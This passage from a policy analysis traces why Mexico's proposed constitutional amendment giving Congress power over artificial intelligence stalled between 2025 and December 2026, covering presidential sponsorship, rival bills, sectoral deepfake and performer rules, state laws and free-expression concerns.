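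### Why the AI amendment waited

Presidential sponsorship best explains the difference. The consultancy Integralia's *Reporte especial de asuntos legislativos* (2026) lists 32 presidential bills among those Congress approved between September 2025 and April 2026, or 49% of the total. Another 30 came from legislators, but most of these had the president's backing or complemented her agenda. Integralia counted only approved bills, so its figures don't show how likely either kind was to pass. They do suggest that a deputy's own proposal, even the majority leader's, needed help from the presidency.

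Another amendment to Article 73, on digitalisation and simpler administrative procedures, fits the pattern. The committee's draft report (Cámara de Diputados, 2025) cites the constitutional clause that lets the president introduce bills, so this amendment too probably came from Sheinbaum. The committee was therefore willing to work on new powers over technology in the same year that Monreal's bill was waiting.

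The wider pattern and Sheinbaum's sponsorship of the extortion amendment are documented. The claim that Monreal's bill stalled for lack of such support is an inference, since neither Sheinbaum, Monreal nor the committee is known to have said so.

The crowded agenda is also documented, but it explains less because it doesn't account for a bill from July overtaking one from February. In the legislature's first year, members filed 1,179 bills and the Chamber approved 75 reports on laws or decrees, according to the Cámara de Diputados (2025). That is about one report for every sixteen bills, although a single report can cover several bills. Most bills wait, so Monreal's was not unusual. But 20 of the 75 reports were constitutional reforms, so there was plenty of room for amendments that the majority wanted.

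Disagreement over content is the explanation with the least support. Deputies are on record as disagreeing about whether an AI law needed the amendment and what should follow it. But there is no known objection in the committee to Monreal's two words, and the idea of giving Congress the power had support in all six parties. Disagreement could more plausibly have delayed the general law meant to follow the amendment. Some deputies may have preferred to settle that law's content before a 180-day deadline began, though none is known to have said so.

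It is also possible that Monreal never pressed hard for his own bill. As coordinator and president of the Jucopo, he was better placed than any other deputy to ask the committee for a vote, but there is no public record that he did so in 2025. 24 Horas (2026) reported that in mid-February 2026, almost exactly a year after filing the bill, he released a video made with AI, saying that the time to legislate had come.

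## Sectoral AI laws and the renewed push for an amendment in 2026

In a February 2026 video, Monreal said that countries had to adapt and legislate, and that political communication now requires knowledge of AI, according to a press report circulated by the Cámara de Diputados (2026). He also promoted the use of AI in politics and a book he had written on the subject. As reported, he set no date for a law and announced nothing about his own amendment.

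He went into more detail on 13 July, in *Regulación* (Monreal Ávila, 2026), a column for El Universal. The law is moving much too slowly for the technology, he writes, and a lack of rules invites arbitrary decisions and concentrates power in a few hands. He is most specific about two risks, and he asks for transparency in both cases:

- Automated systems increasingly support decisions that people used to make. Without ways to inspect these systems, nobody can tell whether they discriminate or violate fundamental rights.
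- Fake videos, digital fraud and manipulated political content can deceive the public when nobody has to disclose where the material came from.

He is vaguer about the influence of those who control data, algorithms and digital infrastructure, which he treats as a matter for democratic debate. He also wants rules that put the public interest first, so that better health care and teaching reach everyone. These are aims more than draft provisions. But his February 2025 bill did not list fake videos or fraud as risks, and deputies can write a rule about them much more easily than one about AI in general.

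### Narrower measures

With federal elections due in 2027, President Sheinbaum said in January 2026 that her electoral reform would regulate AI in campaigns, so that people would know when material was made with it, and would set some fines. According to a Chamber of Deputies report, Daniela Rojas of the Eon Institute said her organisation had found 44 cases in the 2024 elections in which people used AI to discredit candidates' statements or distort the story around a politician or party. It is unclear whether the campaign rules became law.

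Other proposals concern performers. In her April 2026 request for a special committee, Aguilar Gil mentions bills to change the copyright, labour and film laws, partly to protect dubbing actors from synthetic voices and images. The labour-law rules, which Monreal defended, cover consent and pay. Under such rules, a studio that used an actor's dubbing recordings from one film to generate her voice for the sequel would need her agreement and would have to pay her.

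Congress already has the power to legislate on this, because Section X of Article 73 covers labour law and the film industry, and other parts of the article cover copyright. But labour law mainly governs relations between employers and workers, so a company that copied an actor's voice from the internet without hiring her would more naturally fall under copyright law or a general AI law.

The changes to the Federal Criminal Code deal with intimate images made with AI. Since 2021, the code has punished sharing real intimate images without consent, but an AI-made image doesn't show a real event, so a defendant could argue that the existing crime doesn't cover it. A change to the code could remove that doubt. Aguilar Gil also mentions bills against fake audio and video that impersonate people, including public figures. State prosecutors handle most cases of this kind, and changing the federal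 code would not change the states' own criminal codes.

In April 2026 Aguilar Gil described both the performers' rules and the intimate-image changes as bills. Neither has a confirmed vote count, and it is unclear whether the Senate passed them or the official gazette published them as law.

The performers' rules, even if passed, would not have settled the larger question of jobs. On 13 October the Morena deputy Alejandro Carvajal Hidalgo asked the Chamber to take up the replacement of workers by AI. According to *Urge diputado de Morena en punto de acuerdo regular la IA* (Domínguez, 2026), the Federal Labour Law had no specific provisions for regulating or assessing it as a whole. Carvajal mentioned that some countries tax companies that dismiss workers, but his proposal was nonbinding and would not have created such a tax.

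### Sheinbaum's debate and Monreal's promise for September

The president's lack of involvement best explains the amendment's slow progress in 2025. That began to change in the summer of 2026. Gómez (2026) reported in *IA, agentes encubiertos y fármacos, entre los temas de debate* that the federal government planned to open a public debate on AI and digital platforms after the football World Cup ended on 19 July. Monreal said the debate would examine the control, risks and benefits of AI, and the effects of social media on children's mental health.

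Presidential support matters a great deal for a bill's chances. Integralia's *Reporte Legislativo* (2026) covers the session from February to April 2026, when Congress approved 10 of 11 presidential bills but only 7 of 1,830 from legislators:

10 ÷ 11 = 91%

7 ÷ 1,830 = 0.4%

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because three months is a short time for an ordinary bill and many legislators file bills without expecting a vote, but the gap is still very large. Sheinbaum, however, had offered only a debate, and there is no known presidential bill to add AI to Article 73.

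Morena's deputies responded quickly. According to Cuarto Poder's *Morena se prepara para legislar sobre la Inteligencia Artificial*, Claudia Rivera Vivanco urged her colleagues to start committee work on an AI bill she had filed a few weeks earlier, which emphasised privacy, transparency and anti-corruption measures. On 21 July Monreal announced that AI would be a priority in the session beginning on 1 September. He wanted a legal framework that protected rights and encouraged innovation, Vázquez reported. The five priority projects also included reforms on femicide, Indigenous peoples and insurance, according to El Imparcial's *Diputados alistan cinco reformas prioritarias para septiembre* (2026).

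Monreal was less upbeat a week later, when he told reporters during a controversy over admissions to the National Autonomous University (UNAM) that Congress was late and should already have been legislating on AI and platforms. He said several bills, including his own, had failed to advance (Díaz, 2026, *Ricardo Monreal llama a acelerar la regulación de la inteligencia artificial*). The debate could take place in September.

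This is the clearest evidence that the February 2025 bill had stalled, because it comes from the bill's sponsor more than 17 months after he filed it. Monreal also negotiates the agenda of the chamber where the bill was delayed. "Could take place in September" was a weaker commitment than "priority", and he gave no date for a committee vote with either.

### Jiménez Godoy's amendment

On 6 August Gabriela Jiménez Godoy, one of Monreal's deputy coordinators, filed a new amendment. Congress was in recess, so she presented it to the Permanent Commission. The amendment would supply the constitutional basis that her AI law of April 2025 had not identified. In June she had said deputies were promoting an AI law to protect users and punish abuses without holding back the technology, according to La Verdad's *Morena impulsa ley de IA* (2026).

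Like Monreal, she chose Section XVII of Article 73, but the subject of the new power is different:

- Monreal's text of February 2025 lets Congress legislate on "artificial intelligence".
- Her text lets it pass laws on "the use and implementation" of AI systems, as Vanguardia's *Presentan iniciativa para facultar al Congreso a legislar en materia de IA* (2026) quotes it.

Her wording is clearer but narrower. It would clearly cover a rule requiring a hospital to tell patients when it uses an AI system, but it might not cover a rule about which data a company may use to train a model, since the company could argue that it is not yet using or implementing the system.

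Congress might still be able to regulate training as a matter of information technology or copyright. But if a court disagreed, the states would keep authority over whatever part of the subject the new power did not cover. That would be an odd result for a reform that Morena's deputies have promoted as a way to avoid 32 separate regimes.

Jiménez plans a general law, but the reported wording of the proposed amendment, like Monreal's, doesn't expressly provide for one. In July, Flores Alcántara had argued for a general law based on cooperation between the levels of government. Such a law would be easier to defend if the amendment's wording were clearer.

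Jiménez said the amendment would create legal certainty and protect rights without holding back innovation. She cited estimates that AI could add up to $305 billion to Mexico's economy by 2038, according to La Verdad's *Legislaría Congreso uso de la IA* (2026). An estimate of that size supports adopting AI, and perhaps setting predictable rules, but it has little bearing on which level of government should write those rules.

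She also planned to consult the state legislatures on the general law, but only after the amendment had passed. The legislatures would therefore vote to give Congress the power to pass the law before they were consulted on it. They could still offer opinions afterwards, but they would have lost their strongest means of getting changes. Publishing a draft of the general law before the states voted would have given them more influence, although it might also have slowed the amendment.

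### State laws and the Supreme Court

By August 2026 seven states had AI laws. If the courts read the amendment as making AI a purely federal subject, those laws would be open to challenge. A general law could instead let the states adapt them. The consultation would therefore have mattered more to these seven states than to the rest.

San Luis Potosí, whose own AI law failed, illustrates the uncertainty over who may legislate on AI. In June 2026 the lawyer Jorge Chessal warned that the state's congress had no power to set penalties for AI, according to Pulso San Luis' *Congreso debe tener cautela con ley contra la IA* (2026). If he is right because AI is already a federal matter, the federal Congress has less need of an amendment. If the states still share power over AI, as Monreal's reasoning suggests, their legislators can do more than Chessal allows, particularly because states write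 their own criminal codes. An express power in Article 73 would help settle the matter if its text also explained what the states could still do.

A man tried to register the copyright in a virtual avatar made with an AI program, but the copyright office refused. In July 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the refusal in Direct Amparo 6/2025 because Mexican law recognises only human beings as authors.

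The ruling helps supporters of the amendment only a little. Copyright is already a federal subject, so the case did not depend on whether Congress could legislate. Congress could change the rule on authorship through the copyright law without amending Article 73. The ruling does support the more modest point that courts will settle AI disputes one at a time, under statutes written for other purposes, until Congress passes something more specific.

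### The free-expression objection

El Financiero's *Regulación de redes sociales y de IA* (2026) reported that specialists warned in July that Morena's plans for AI and social media could lead to a law that encouraged censorship. San Luis Potosí's failed law had raised the same concern about free expression. A broad ban on fake images of public figures, for example, could cover a satirical video of a governor as well as a forged confession. Criminal penalties would make the problem worse, because people who are unsure what a prosecutor would consider illegal may avoid lawful satire.

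Monreal's July column contains a partial reply. He calls regulation a compass, rejects the idea that it must obstruct innovation, and asks for the origin of fake content to be disclosed. A labelling rule would allow the satirical video to circulate as long as its maker said it was AI-made. The rule would still need exceptions for trivial edits and someone to decide who had broken it, but it would be much less restrictive than a ban.

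The amendment would not prohibit any speech, and the Constitution's existing protections for expression would apply to any law that followed. This is a stronger reply to the objection to the amendment than to the objection to the general law, which had no agreed text. The government had combined the debates on AI and social media, so critics had some reason to fear that a law about automated systems would end up regulating what people post.

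### The special committee

On 21 April, Aguilar Gil proposed a committee of deputies from every party, in proportion to their seats, to design a national AI law. It would have worked with universities, civil society and all three levels of government until it had finished. But her proposal only urged the Jucopo to put the idea to the full Chamber. If deputies approved it, they would still have needed another vote to create the committee. No approval of either step has been confirmed.

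The idea came back on 6 October, when Pedro Haces Barba, a union leader and another of Monreal's deputy coordinators, said a committee of legislators on AI would be ready within two weeks, according to *Alistan comisión para limitar atrocidades humanas de la IA* (Domínguez, 2026). He wanted different rules for different uses, since asking a chatbot for a love song carries less risk than asking it what to do in a medical emergency. He also suggested that a tribunal of scientists, independent of the government, supervise how the law was applied.

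His announcement suggests that the committee proposed in April was not yet at work. A week later Carvajal welcomed the plan but still treated the committee as not yet set up, and asked for the science, economy and labour authorities to take part. The two weeks Haces had set ended on 20 October, and there is no known record of the committee starting work by then or afterwards.

### The position in December 2026

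The constitutional amendment had probably not yet been approved when La República published *Cámara de Diputados de México reconoció regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) on 14 September. The headline says the Chamber "recognised" the regulation of AI in politics, which could suggest that the amendment had passed, but neither the headline nor the summary below it reports a vote. The summary refers to a parliamentary group that would support Sheinbaum's call for progress *una vez aprobada la reforma constitucional*, which most naturally means "once the constitutional reform is approved".

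Carvajal was much clearer on 13 October, when he said that there were some discussions in the Chamber but still no AI law, Domínguez reported. This is the latest dated record found of the legislation's status.

No committee report or vote on either Monreal's or Jiménez's amendment is known from September to early December 2026, and neither amendment is known to have appeared in the official gazette. Votes on AI in both chambers and in the state legislatures would probably have been noticed, although an amendment could have passed after Carvajal spoke. The reform that abolished the telecommunications institute took 30 days from the deputies' vote to publication.

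Both amendments were therefore most likely still pending on 5 December, more than 21 months after Monreal filed his and about four months after Jiménez filed hers. Mexico had no general AI law. Monreal had promised to make AI a priority for the session, which was due to end on 15 December.
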